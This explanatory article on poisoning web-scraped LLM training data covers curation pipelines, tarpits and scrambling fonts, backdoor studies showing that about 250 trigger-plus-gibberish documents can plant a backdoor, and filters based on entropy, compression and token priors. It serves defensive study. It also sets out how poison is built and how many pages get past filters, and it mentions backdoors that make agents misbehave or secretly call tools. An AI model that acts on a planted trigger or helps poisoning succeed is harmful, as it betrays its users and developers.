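# Filtering Poison from Web-Scraped Training Data: Detecting Random Text and Choosing Between Source-Level and Passage-Level Screening

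## How web pages become training data, and how poison gets among them

A large language model learns to predict text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. A modern training set holds trillions of tokens, and much of the text comes from the web, where anyone can publish. Some people publish text there to change or damage the models that will learn from it, and security researchers call such text poison. Some of this poison consists of tokens drawn at random, so one obvious defence is to screen for text that looks random. This raises the questions of whether a filter can detect poison by its randomness and, if it can, whether it should discard the passage, the whole page or the whole website.

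### From a crawl to a training set

A small cycling club might post a six-paragraph race report on its website, with a menu above it and a cookie notice below. A crawler, a program that downloads pages and follows the links in them, would then fetch the page. Many public training sets start from Common Crawl, an open archive of such downloads. *OpenWebMath* (2023), a paper on a corpus of mathematical web text, puts the archive at over 200 billion pages. The archive stores each page's HTML, the code a browser uses to display it. A fixed sequence of steps, called the curation pipeline, then turns the HTML into training text or discards it. The pipeline behind FineWeb, a public English dataset, is reasonably representative of the others. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes how it reduced 96 Common Crawl snapshots to 15 trillion tokens.

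The pipeline checks the page's address against a blocklist, which for FineWeb covers adult sites. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes an earlier pipeline of the same type, which runs this check before any step that needs heavy computation. A blocklist can remove a whole source, meaning a website or domain, without examining its text. The cycling club's page passes because its site isn't on the list.

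Next, an extraction program strips the HTML down to the main text. It removes the menu and the cookie notice but keeps the race report, so this step already filters out passages without discarding the page. The choice of program affects how well the trained model performs. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project that compares ways of curating the same raw crawl, tested two extractors against the ready-made text files that Common Crawl supplies. Models trained on the output of either extractor scored at least 2.5 points higher on the project's main set of benchmarks.

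A small classifier then estimates how likely the text is to be English. FineWeb keeps a page that scores at least 0.65 and drops the whole page otherwise. About 40% of all documents pass, according to *FineWeb2* (2025), which built a multilingual dataset from the other 60%. The share varies with the sample. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of tools that people deploy against AI crawlers, found that only 28.1% of pages drawn from six crawls of 2026 were in English.

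Quality filters come after that. Most are simple rules about form, such as whether most words contain a letter, whether common words like "the" appear, or whether lines repeat. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), FineWeb's rules come from two older corpora, MassiveText and C4, and most of them judge a page as a whole. FineWeb left out a C4 rule that deletes any line that does not end in a punctuation mark. Some datasets add a learned classifier on top. FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb, keeps only pages that such a classifier rates as educational, which would probably exclude the race report. Its stricter version keeps 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens.

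Deduplication removes copies. FineWeb's method, MinHash, computes a set of numerical fingerprints from the short word sequences in each page and treats pages with many matching fingerprints as near-duplicates. If a regional newspaper reprinted the race report, one of the two pages goes. Other pipelines cut more finely. CCNet, an early Common Crawl pipeline, deduplicates by paragraph, and RefinedWeb also deletes exact repeated strings inside pages that it otherwise keeps. (FineWeb runs deduplication before the C4 rules, so the order of these last two steps is not the same everywhere.)

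RefinedWeb kept roughly one web page in eight. Its language test discarded about half of all documents, and quality filtering and deduplication each halved the remainder. Source code is filtered differently. The pipeline for StarCoder2, a family of code models, takes files from public repositories, selects them by licence, applies rules about syntax and structure, and removes near-duplicates.

### Three kinds of poison

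Which of these filters might catch a piece of poison depends on how the text reads. The crudest kind is random-token text, a string of tokens or characters drawn at random, with no grammar or meaning, so knowing one token doesn't help predict the next. An invented example is "velvet 47 ;; osk Tuesday{ ration lumen thr clasp".

Markov text takes a little more work to produce. A generator counts which words follow each word, or each short run of words, in a body of real writing. It then writes new text by picking each word at random, with probabilities based on those counts. The result might be "The committee voted to close the bridge was painted by her second husband in March." Any three or four neighbouring words could appear on a genuine page, but the sentence as a whole makes no sense.

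Fluent poison reads like normal prose or code but is false, broken or biased. An example in prose is "The Danube rises in the Carpathians and flows north into the Baltic Sea" (it rises in the Black Forest and ends in the Black Sea). An example in code is a function named "larger" that returns the smaller of two numbers.

Poison also varies in purpose. Some is meant only to make a model worse, while some plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular string, called the trigger. Without the trigger the model works normally, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the fault. The poisoned documents create the backdoor by pairing the trigger with the unwanted behaviour often enough for the model to learn the connection. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding that just 250 documents are enough for models of up to 13 billion parameters.

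In a backdoor attack, the random part of a poisoned page can be small, which matters when deciding whether to screen individual passages. The trigger may be a single odd token in an ordinary sentence, and the behaviour may be a burst of gibberish after several hundred words of real text. A score for the whole page would then mostly reflect the ordinary text.

### Who produces it

Researchers created the poison whose effects on models are best documented, in order to learn what an attacker could do. Zhang and colleagues ran published attacks through curation pipelines, including a rare word that changes how a classifier rates film reviews, an attack that corrupts code-completion models, and a trigger that switches off a chatbot's refusals.

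Site owners have a more immediate complaint, which is that AI crawlers can overload a small server. One company's crawler visited the repair site iFixit more than a million times in a day, according to 404 Media's *Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots*. The article introduced Nepenthes, a crawler tarpit that a pseudonymous programmer released in January 2025. A crawler tarpit is software that answers crawlers with an endless maze of generated pages. Nepenthes deliberately loads each page slowly and fills it with Markov text and random links that lead only to more such pages. A second tarpit, iocaine, sits in front of a real website and serves garbage to suspected AI crawlers and the normal pages to everyone else. Zhang and colleagues ran a test crawler on a local copy of iocaine. Each request turned up 4.37 new addresses on average, and the crawler still had 5,053 addresses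 waiting when it reached its limit of 1,500 requests. On a static site built for comparison, it ran out of addresses after 395 requests.

Tarpits mainly waste a crawler's time and bandwidth, and the nonsense they serve is partly a by-product, whereas Poison Fountain is meant to harm the models themselves. Its operators run a service that generates new faulty code and technical prose for every request, and participating website owners pass crawlers' requests on to it. Futurism reported in January 2026 that the project had launched the week before, although Zhang and colleagues date the release to December 2025. On the project's website, the operators agree with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton that machine intelligence threatens the human species, and write that "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems." Red Hot Cyber, citing a report in The Register, wrote that five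 people were involved, some of them employees of major American AI companies. It traced the idea to research that the AI company Anthropic published in October 2025 on how few malicious documents a poisoner needs. Activity on the project's Reddit forum also suggests that it is small, since the developer wrote 53.6% of the posts with a known author. The developer announced 11 new versions of the generator there between February and June 2026, so a filter tuned to one version may face another within weeks.

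The newest method, the scrambling font, exploits the difference between the text a reader sees and the HTML a scraper collects. ShieldFont, by a Brazilian design studio and a Danish type foundry, puts decoy words in the HTML and uses the font's own substitution rules to draw the real words on screen. Fstoppers' *A New Font Reads Normally to You but Feeds AI Scrapers Nonsense* repeats an example in which the screen shows a knight riding his horse into battle, but the HTML has "engine" in place of "horse". TechSpot's *This free font can trick AI scrapers into swallowing gibberish* (2026) explains that about a quarter of the words change and that each decoy has the same grammatical role as the word it replaces. The output is therefore close to fluent poison, not gibberish. ShieldFont's makers found that about one in ten passages that had passed FineWeb-Edu's classifier still passed after the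 swap, and they do not claim that the font damages models.

Sans AI, a font from the Royal Melbourne Institute of Technology, instead replaces each character with a random code that only the document's own copy of the font can turn back into a letter. Its developers say scraped text "comes out as nonsense" (quoted in Gach, 2026, *New 'Machine Resistant' Font Can't Be Read By AI*). The programmer Tom MacWright examined how the tool works and was unimpressed. He reports in *Sans AI* (2026) that the option for social media contains no font and relies on reversed reading order and Cyrillic letters that resemble Latin ones. The option for web pages uses the random codes, but it also inserts a hidden notice in plain English telling AI systems to keep out. A scraper would collect a readable paragraph followed by a block of meaningless codes, which is awkward for any filter that must keep or drop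 the whole page. With both fonts, anyone can recover the words from a screenshot, and blind readers' software reads the scrambled version aloud.

Finally, manipulators want a model to say something in particular. There is less evidence for this, and the best-known cases concern search rather than training. In June 2026, an AI answer in the search engine DuckDuckGo falsely stated that the US president and vice president had died of rabies. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, linked the error to a Reddit group that plants such stories to mislead AI models. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist whose invented article about hot-dog-eating reporters reached leading chatbots in less than 24 hours. That is too fast for training, which suggests that the chatbots looked the page up while answering. Forethought's research note *ML research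 directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) describes an attacker who would use poison to give advanced AI systems secret loyalties and then seize power with their help. No known incident matches this threat model.

Much of the random text on the web is unintentional. When software reads a file in the wrong character encoding, "café" turns into "cafÃ©", and a whole page in a non-Latin script can turn into a string of accented capitals and symbols. Servers deliver images or compressed files labeled as text. Abandoned sites fill up with broken templates and machine-generated comments. A randomness filter will also encounter this kind of text, and the text alone doesn't show whether anyone meant harm.

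### How much of it arrives

Crawlers readily download generated pages. Silvers (2026), in *Feeding the Crawlers*, describes a fictitious company's website with practically unlimited generated pages and no throttling of visitors. The site served a billion requests in five months, over three quarters of them to five bots. The busiest bot, from Alibaba's Qwen, made 247.6 million requests and checked robots.txt, the file that lists what crawlers may visit, 91 times. Silvers also noticed that subdomains seemed to attract extra traffic, and suspects that many bots treat each one as a separate website. If so, it is unclear whether a site's subdomains should count as one source or several.

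Archives keep far less than crawlers fetch. Zhang and colleagues identified eight public addresses that Reddit users had disclosed as serving generated text, and searched Common Crawl's first six crawls of 2026 for their output. They found 564 distinct documents, which came from three of the eight. Of the other five, one blocked AI crawlers, one produced its text in the browser so that the archive stored an empty page, and one returned only rate-limit errors. Another 4,353 documents came from two sites that belong to iocaine's developer and had not been disclosed on Reddit. All these documents are a tiny share of the billions of pages in the archive, but at least one Nepenthes page from 2025 reached FineWeb.

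Reddit users disagree about whether such text gets past the filters. In 43 threads with testable claims about these tools, users asserted that the output passes in 11 and expected the filters to remove it in 16.

### Entropy and perplexity

To settle that kind of dispute one needs a measure of randomness, and two are in common use. Entropy is the average unpredictability of a source of symbols, in bits per symbol. If the possible symbols have probabilities *p*, then

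H = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over all the symbols. A fair coin has two outcomes of probability ½, which gives H = 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten is easier to guess, and its entropy is only 0.47 bits. A fair die has six equally likely faces and an entropy of log₂ 6, about 2.58 bits.

Perplexity measures how poorly a particular language model predicts a particular text. The model reads the text from the start and assigns a probability to each token given the ones before it. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

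PPL = exp( −(1/N) Σ ln p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) )

for a text of N tokens t₁ to t_N. A model that gives each side of a coin probability ½ has a perplexity of 2 on any series of tosses, and one that gives each face of a die probability ⅙ has a perplexity of 6. The number can therefore be read as the count of equally likely options among which the model is, in effect, choosing.

The two measures no longer correspond when the model assigns the wrong probabilities to the source's outputs. Suppose a model assigns a probability of one half to a six and one tenth to each other face of a die. On a long series of throws from a fair die, its perplexity rises to about 7.6, although the die's entropy has not changed. On an unbroken run of sixes, its perplexity falls to 2. Because perplexity depends on the model as well as the text, changing a filter's scoring model can change which texts it rejects.

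Perplexity clearly distinguishes random tokens from ordinary text. Ordinary FineWeb text had a median perplexity of 42 under the scoring model that Zhang and colleagues used. Tokens drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would have an expected perplexity of at least 50,000 under any model, because no model can do better than treat them all as equally likely. The false sentence about the Danube would score close to honest encyclopedia prose, since nearly every word in it is likely in its context.

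## What random text does to a model, and how much a filter may miss

How good a filter has to be depends on what the text it misses would do to the model. Random text scattered through a training set does little harm, even when it makes up a fifth of the data, but a few hundred documents that pair random text with a trigger can give a model a working backdoor. A filter that removes 90% of random text would therefore be more than adequate against scattered noise but might not stop a backdoor.

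### Random text without a trigger

Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, trained several copies of GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters. They trained one copy on OpenWebText, a public collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to, and the others on versions of it in which 1%, 5% or 20% of the data was noise. To make the noise, they drew tokens uniformly at random from GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000, then raised the frequency of about a hundred tokens because the garbled web pages they had looked at also overused a few. Each run processed about 197 billion tokens, roughly 25 times the size of the dataset, so the same random sequences probably recurred many times during training.

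The researchers then measured each model's loss on clean text. Loss is the quantity that training reduces, and it equals the natural logarithm of perplexity. With 5% noise, the loss was about 0.2% higher than the clean model's, and with 20% noise it was about 1% higher. For a model with a loss of 3, a 1% rise multiplies the perplexity by e^0.03, or about 1.03. Part of the rise came from the noisy models training on less real text, and the gap shrank when the researchers compared models that had trained equally long on clean text. They also trained a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters on data with 5% noise. After 100,000 steps its loss was 2.83, compared with 2.82 without noise.

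Their explanation for the small effect assumes that clean text and noise never share a context, so that no sequence of tokens could come from both. The loss on the mixed data is then a weighted average,

L_mixed = (1 − α) L_clean + α L_noise

where α is the share of noise. Take a model trained only on clean text, and let p_c be the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that it gives to the correct next token in clean text, and p_n the same for noise. Suppose the model now adapts to the noise, giving up a small amount ε of p_c and gaining ε/k on p_n. The clean term of the loss rises by about (1 − α)ε/p_c and the noise term falls by about αε/(k p_n). Adapting therefore lowers the total loss only if

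α p_c > (1 − α) k p_n

The important quantity is k, the clean accuracy the model loses for each unit it gains on noise. For random tokens k is large, because there is almost nothing to learn. When α is small, adapting to the noise doesn't improve the model's overall fit to the mixed data, so the best model for that data is as good on clean text as before. When α is larger, some adaptation does improve the fit, but as long as k is large enough, the clean accuracy lost is at most of the order of α p_c − (1 − α) k p_n. After several random tokens, a model can predict that more will follow and spread its guesses evenly, and this need not affect its predictions on ordinary sentences.

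The theory also implies that noise that is easier to learn should raise the loss on clean text less. Ru and colleagues tested this by replacing the uniform noise with tokens drawn from a bell curve over the token numbers, narrow enough that most draws fell among about 2,000 of the 50,000 tokens. This lowers the entropy from about 15.6 bits per token to about 11. At a 5% share, models trained with this Gaussian noise had a lower loss on both their own noise and clean text than models trained with uniform noise.

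The researchers acknowledge that their argument describes the best possible model for the mixed data, not the path that training takes. The argument also depends on the assumption about contexts, which is reasonable for random tokens but not for Markov text, because short runs of Markov text look like genuine writing and are harder for a model to separate from it. The result is therefore not evidence that the output of crawler tarpits is harmless.

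Ru and colleagues also warn that random noise may make a model worse at practical tasks, and report a drop in accuracy of about 1.5%, but their results support this only for Gaussian noise. To measure accuracy, they froze each model and trained either a linear classifier or a small neural network on its internal features. The four tasks included judging the sentiment of a review and the topic of a newsgroup post.

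| Noise in the training data | Average accuracy, linear classifier (%) | Average accuracy, small neural network (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.16 | 71.02 |
| 1% uniform | 71.28 | 71.55 |
| 5% uniform | 71.13 | 70.93 |
| 20% uniform | 71.26 | 71.26 |
| Gaussian | 69.78 | 71.08 |

With uniform noise, the averages stay within about half a point of the clean model's, and four of the six are higher. The only clear drop is 1.4 points, for Gaussian noise with a linear classifier. More than half of that drop comes from one task, fine-grained sentiment, and the drop disappears when the neural network replaces the linear classifier. Still, the Gaussian model had a lower loss than its counterpart with uniform noise, so loss is an imperfect guide to usefulness. Four classification tasks and a very small model are weak evidence either way. On text from arXiv and Wikipedia, the models trained with uniform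 noise had a lower loss than the clean one.

A filter doesn't have to catch all noise of this kind. If 5% of a corpus is random text and a filter removes nine-tenths of it, about 0.5% of the remaining corpus is random, half the smallest amount that Ru and colleagues tested. Leaving that much in mainly wastes computation.

### Random text tied to a trigger

The outcome is very different when the same string comes before every piece of nonsense. For *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of Dolma, a public corpus. In one set of runs, 0.1% of the tokens came from invented chats in which the user's message contained a trigger and the reply was a string of random characters. The aim was a denial-of-service attack, a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish when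 the trigger appears in a prompt.

Developers fine-tune a model after this first stage of training, called pretraining, and before releasing it. In this study, the models were trained to imitate good answers and then to prefer better answers to worse ones. The backdoor survived, even though all of the fine-tuning data was clean. When the prompt contained the trigger, the poisoned models answered with gibberish up to 100% of the time. Without the trigger, they were no more likely to do so than clean models. The researchers counted an answer as gibberish if its perplexity under a separate language model exceeded 100, and a filter could apply much the same test to training text.

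When they repeated the attack with less poison, 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and the backdoor still persisted at 0.001%, which is one million tokens out of 100 billion. But a backdoor meant to make the model comply with harmful requests had no measurable effect on safety after fine-tuning, even at 0.1%. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) later planted a more complex backdoor that makes a software agent misbehave, and it survived clean fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It worked more often in larger models and less often at lower poison rates. But *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), which tested planted comments, found that larger models kept proportionally less of the bias after fine-tuning.

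Poisoning 0.001% of a 15-trillion-token corpus like FineWeb would take 150 million tokens. If an attacker needed to poison a fixed share of the data, larger training sets would be harder to attack. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by holding the number of poisoned documents fixed while the models and datasets grew. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the most out of a given amount of computation. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of data. They used 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and repeated each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

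Each poisoned document consisted of an excerpt from a real document, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The researchers scattered these documents at random through the training data. To test a model, they had it continue 300 passages of ordinary text with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger increased perplexity by more than 50.

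With 250 documents, the attack succeeded at every model size, and the increase was above 200 by the end of training. With 100 documents, it failed. Training on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model did not protect the 13-billion-parameter model. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. The untargeted noise that raised GPT-2's loss by 1% made up 20% of the data, about 125,000 times the poison's share for the largest model.

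The separation of contexts that protects a model from scattered noise probably also helps explain why so little poison is enough. Clean text never contains the trigger, so training on it doesn't counteract what the model learns from the poisoned documents. The model can learn to write gibberish after the trigger without getting worse at anything else. Souly and colleagues note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the greater amount of clean text they train on and so explain why model size doesn't matter.

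They found the same pattern with other behaviours. In one experiment they resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model from its halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. At poison rates from 0.1% to 5%, success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model saw. The attack needed more examples when they were packed densely into the same training steps, possibly because the model then had fewer separate chances to learn from them. In fine-tuning, increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference.

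This evidence has two gaps that matter to a defender. Souly and colleagues did not put their pretrained models through realistic fine-tuning, so we don't know whether a backdoor from 250 documents would reach the finished product. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. For Zhang, Rando and colleagues, the smallest amount of gibberish whose effect clearly persisted was one million tokens, more than twice what the 250 documents contain.

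The other gap is that the researchers put the poisoned documents straight into the training data, so no crawler had to find them and no extraction program, quality filter or deduplication step could remove them. More than half of a typical document was random tokens, so a filter that looks for randomness should catch it fairly easily. Zhang, Rando and colleagues thought that perplexity filters might detect their gibberish, depending on where the attacker placed it, but didn't run any. The figure of 250 is therefore the number of documents that must reach the training set, and the researchers didn't measure how many an attacker would have to publish to get them there.

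### Does the number or the share matter?

The finding of a near-constant number applies to backdoors. For general damage, the share of poison still seems to matter, according to a theoretical paper of September 2026. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, trained models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text mixed with the same type of chat, a trigger followed by random characters. They did not measure whether the trigger worked. They measured how much worse the poisoned models became at predicting clean text, and found that the relative increase in perplexity, Δ, approximately follows a power law,

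Δ ≈ C ε^a

where ε is now the share of poisoned tokens. The exponent a determines how much a defender gains by removing poison. Cutting the poison to a tenth cuts the damage to a tenth if a = 1, and to a hundredth if a = 2.

The exponents that Halder and colleagues measured were not whole numbers, whereas simple theory would predict a = 2. In that theory, a little poison moves the model's best settings by a distance proportional to ε, and because the loss curve is almost flat near its lowest point, the loss grows with the square of that distance. The paper's main contribution is a simplified model that can produce exponents that are not whole numbers. In it, rare and extreme examples provide much of the useful signal. Discarding the most extreme values limits the influence of poison but also loses some of that signal, and the best compromise depends on ε.

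The exponent depends on how plentiful the data is. One poisoned example can overwhelm a parameter that learns from only a handful of clean examples, but many clean examples dilute the poison. For one typical setting of the simplified model, the exponent is 0.5 when data is scarce, so a filter that removes 99% of the poison would reduce the damage to a tenth. When data is plentiful, the exponent is 1, and the same filter would reduce the damage to a hundredth. Whether real language models behave like this depends on assumptions that the researchers describe as open questions.

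Sensitivity to gibberish also changed with model size in the experiments. At the end of the planned training, larger models had a higher exponent a and a higher constant C. A higher C means more damage when the poison rate is high, but a higher a means the damage falls faster as the rate drops. Larger models could therefore be more sensitive than smaller ones to heavy poisoning and less sensitive to light poisoning, depending on where the curves cross.

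These results narrow the constant-number finding but don't contradict it. The same 250 documents made up a share of the training data about 22 times smaller for the largest model of Souly and colleagues than for the smallest. If a were 1, the general damage would also be about 22 times smaller, even though the backdoor worked equally well in both models. This calculation is only an illustration, because Halder and colleagues used higher poison rates than backdoor studies do and warn that the law may change at very low rates.

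The number of poisoned examples needed also varies with the behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors that make an agent secretly call a tool, reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, but no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750, even when they made up 49% of the data. Success became common from about 1,000. The best available figure for gibberish in pretraining is 250, but it would be unwise to assume that every attack needs the same number.

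### The standard a filter must meet

Let n be the number of poisoned documents that must reach the training set, and p the survival rate, the share of them still present after filtering. If an attacker plants m pages, about mp survive on average. The attack needs mp to be at least n, so the attacker must plant

m = n / p

With no filter, p = 1 and 250 pages are enough. If 1.2% of pages survive, the attacker needs 250 / 0.012, or about 21,000. With exactly that many, fewer than 250 would survive about half the time. If the behaviour needs 1,000 documents, the attacker needs about 83,000 pages at the same survival rate.

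If an attacker plants m pages, a defender must keep the survival rate below n/m for fewer than n to survive. Since 100 documents failed and 250 succeeded, the threshold for gibberish lies between them, and a careful defender would set n to 100.

| Pages planted | Survival rate that lets 250 through | Survival rate that lets 100 through |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 25% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 2.5% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.25% | 0.1% |
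| 1,000,000 | 0.025% | 0.01% |

A filter that removes 99% of poisoned pages works well against an attacker who plants 1,000, because only about ten remain. If the attacker plants 100,000, about 1,000 remain, which is four times as many as the attack needs. No fixed percentage is good enough in general, because the percentage a filter must remove depends on how much an attacker can publish.

Generating pages is easy, as the site that served a billion requests in five months shows, but getting them into an archive is harder. *Anti-AI in the Wild* identified about 4,900 documents of generated text in Common Crawl's first six crawls of 2026, less than a quarter of the 21,000 in the example. If a crawl stores one planted page in ten and 1.2% of those survive the filters, the attacker in the example must publish about 208,000 pages.

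Two filters that each let through 10% of the poison let through 1% together if their mistakes are unrelated. By the formula, the attacker then needs 25,000 pages instead of 2,500. If both filters rely on the same feature, the second removes little that the first missed, and the combined survival rate stays close to 10%.

The same problem affects p itself. Pages from one generator resemble one another, so a rule may remove nearly all of them or nearly none, and an average over several kinds of poison can hide this. A survival rate therefore applies only to a particular filter and a particular kind of poison. If an attacker finds a kind that the filter ignores, the survival rate is close to 1 and the attack again needs only about 250 pages. Filtering increases the number of pages an attack needs, sometimes a hundredfold, but it doesn't rule the attack out.

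A poisoned document should count as surviving a filter only if both the trigger and the behaviour that goes with it remain. If the filter deletes the random passage but keeps the rest of the page, the page no longer trains the model to write gibberish, so counting every page that remains would overstate the danger.

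## Measuring randomness: symbol counts, compression, token frequencies and language models

Filters for random text compare a passage with some expectation of what text is like, and they differ in where that expectation comes from. The cheapest measures use only the passage's own symbols. More expensive ones use the token frequencies of a whole corpus or the predictions of a language model. Three short passages make the differences visible:

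- Ordinary prose, from the cycling club's race report: "The riders left the square at nine and reached the first climb after an hour."
- Markov text: "The committee voted to close the bridge was painted by her second husband in March."
- Random tokens: "velvet 47 ;; osk Tuesday{ ration lumen thr clasp"

None of the measures has a natural cutoff, but a defender can score a large sample of ordinary text and set the cutoff at a chosen percentile. A cutoff at the 99th percentile produces false alarms on 1% of ordinary text, meaning the filter treats that honest text as poison. Many published filters instead rank a whole corpus and keep a fixed share of it.

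### Entropy from a text's own counts

The entropy formula needs a probability for each symbol, and the simplest estimate is the symbol's share of the text. If symbol s occurs n times in a text of N symbols, its estimated probability is n/N, and the estimated entropy is

Ĥ = −Σ (n/N) log₂ (n/N)

The race sentence has 15 words. "The" occurs three times and the rest occur once each, which gives an entropy of 3.59 bits per word. The Markov sentence, in which "the" occurs twice, has 3.77 bits. The random passage has ten different tokens, so its entropy is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, which makes it the least random of the three by this measure.

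The estimate is too low because the text is short. Entropy estimated from the symbol counts of a text with N symbols cannot exceed log₂ N bits, which it reaches when no symbol repeats. A plausible length for the burst of gibberish in a backdoor document is 650 tokens, which limits the estimate to log₂ 650, about 9.3 bits, however random the tokens are. If they were drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, the true entropy would be log₂ 200,000, about 17.6 bits. In 650 such draws one expects about one repeated pair, so the estimate would be almost exactly 9.3 bits, more than 8 bits too low. The standard correction for small samples, named after Miller and Madow, adds only about 0.7 bits here. For the estimate to reach 17.6 bits, the text would need at least 200,000 tokens, the length of a long novel.

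An estimate that is far too low can still be useful for comparison. English prose of 650 tokens repeats its commas, full stops and most common words many times, so its estimate is about 7.5 bits by a rough calculation, nearly 2 bits below that of the random text. But the cutoff has to change with the length of the passage, since the estimate for 100 tokens cannot exceed 6.6 bits, whatever the tokens are. A price list or an index of names would also score close to the random text, because it repeats few words.

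Counts also ignore order. Shuffling the words of the race report would not change its score. A Markov generator picks words at roughly the rates they occur in its source, so its output should score about as high as the source. It may even look richer. Zhang and colleagues applied a standard index of vocabulary diversity to pages from the tarpit Nepenthes. The pages scored 135 and 187, depending on the text used to train the generator, while FineWeb scored 91.

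Counting characters instead of tokens eases the problem of length, because a thousand characters are enough to estimate the frequencies of a small alphabet. English letters and spaces have an entropy of about 4 bits per character, compared with 6.6 bits for characters drawn uniformly from the 95 printable ASCII characters. This difference helps detect strings of random characters, but it is much less useful for detecting random tokens, because most tokens are words or pieces of words and contain letters in fairly normal proportions.

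### Compression

A compression program takes some account of the order of symbols. Gzip, for example, replaces any string that has occurred shortly before with a pointer to the earlier copy, and then gives common symbols shorter codes. The compression ratio is the original size divided by the compressed size. Long English texts usually reach a ratio between 2 and 3. Characters drawn uniformly from the 95 printable ones cannot average more than about 1.2, because each takes up 8 bits and carries 6.57 bits of information. Random tokens fall in between, since gzip can exploit their uneven letter frequencies but finds few repeated phrases. A defender can set both a lower and an upper cutoff, since a very low ratio suggests random text and a very high one suggests repetition.

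This measure also works poorly on short passages. A single sentence repeats almost nothing, and gzip adds 18 bytes of its own to every file, so it would make all three example passages longer. It can help to give the compressor a body of ordinary text first and count only the extra bytes that the passage adds. The compressor then acts as a crude language model, and the result depends on the reference text. Markov text still adds few bytes, because it consists of short phrases that real writers use.

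### Comparison with token frequencies across the corpus

When a filter counts symbols only within a passage, "osk" and "hour" look alike, since each occurs once. A table of frequencies for the whole corpus shows that one is far rarer than the other. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, built a filter on such a table. They call a token's share of the corpus its prior, because it is the probability one would give the token before reading any context. For each document they compute

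μ = the mean of ln p(t)

σ = the standard deviation of p(t)

over all the tokens t in the document, where p(t) is the prior. They find the median of μ and the median of σ across the corpus and discard the documents that lie farthest from either median, in both directions, until the desired amount of text remains.

The reasoning comes from linguistics. The most frequent tokens are mostly function words such as "the" and "is", while less frequent ones are mostly content words such as "doorstep". Well-formed writing in a given language contains the two in fairly steady proportions, so a document with unusual proportions is probably badly formed.

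Suppose, for simplicity, that every function word has a prior of 1 in 50 and every content word a prior of 1 in 20,000. The race sentence and the Markov sentence each have seven function words and eight content words, so they have identical scores: μ = (7 ln 0.02 + 8 ln 0.00005)/15, about −7.1, and σ is about 0.01. The random passage has no function words. Even if its tokens were all as common as ordinary content words, μ would be −9.9 and σ would be zero. Rare fragments like "osk" would push μ lower.

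This measure works much better on short passages than a text's own counts do, because every token adds information from the table. If tokens were independent, the mean of ten tokens of prose would have a standard deviation of about 0.95, which would put the random passage three standard deviations from the average for prose. With 100 tokens, it would be more than nine standard deviations away.

Seo and colleagues tested the filter for data quality, not against attackers. They cut a 6.3-billion-token sample of Dolma into blocks of 512 tokens, used each filter to keep half of the blocks, and trained language models on the results. They then measured accuracy on 20 benchmarks, scaled so that 0 means random guessing and 100 a perfect score. A model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 9.2 after the prior-based filter, 8.2 after a perplexity filter and 5.8 with no extra filter. The corresponding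 averages for a model with 137 million parameters were 6.7, 5.3 and 5.0. The differences are small, and all of the models are weak. In three of the five skill categories, the larger model did slightly better after the perplexity filter. The prior-based filter's overall lead came from language understanding and symbolic problems such as arithmetic.

The advantage in speed is much larger. Seo and colleagues report that the prior-based filter is more than 1,000 times faster than perplexity filtering, but their own figures give a lower ratio. The prior-based filter took 15 minutes on ordinary processors and the perplexity filter took 216 GPU-hours, a ratio of 864 between two different kinds of hardware. In elapsed time, the perplexity filter ran for 27 hours on eight GPUs, about 108 times as long. Counting token frequencies in a 1% sample of the corpus took only about 70 seconds and led to almost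 the same choice of outliers as using the whole corpus.

An experiment in the paper's appendix was meant to check that the filter would spare technical writing, but it also comes close to a test on planted text. The researchers took 1,000 typical blocks and inserted invented terms, each made by joining two of the rarest tokens in the vocabulary. They counted a block as normal if its score stayed within the middle half of the ranking. With seven terms, or 14 of the 512 tokens, 98% of the blocks stayed normal. With nine terms, 67% did. The filter would therefore tolerate a few rare terms in a chemistry paper, but it would also miss a backdoor trigger of one or two rare tokens. It would be more likely to notice several hundred random tokens in the same block.

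Seo and colleagues acknowledge that their filter cannot detect nonsense with a normal balance of function and content words. A document's score also depends on the rest of the corpus. When the researchers mixed Chinese text into an English corpus at 1% of its size, nearly all of the Chinese documents were among the 10% of documents classed as outliers. At 20%, they were in that group about as often as expected by chance. Poison that made up a large share of a corpus might look normal in the same way, so a defender could take the frequencies from an older corpus.

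### Perplexity under an n-gram model

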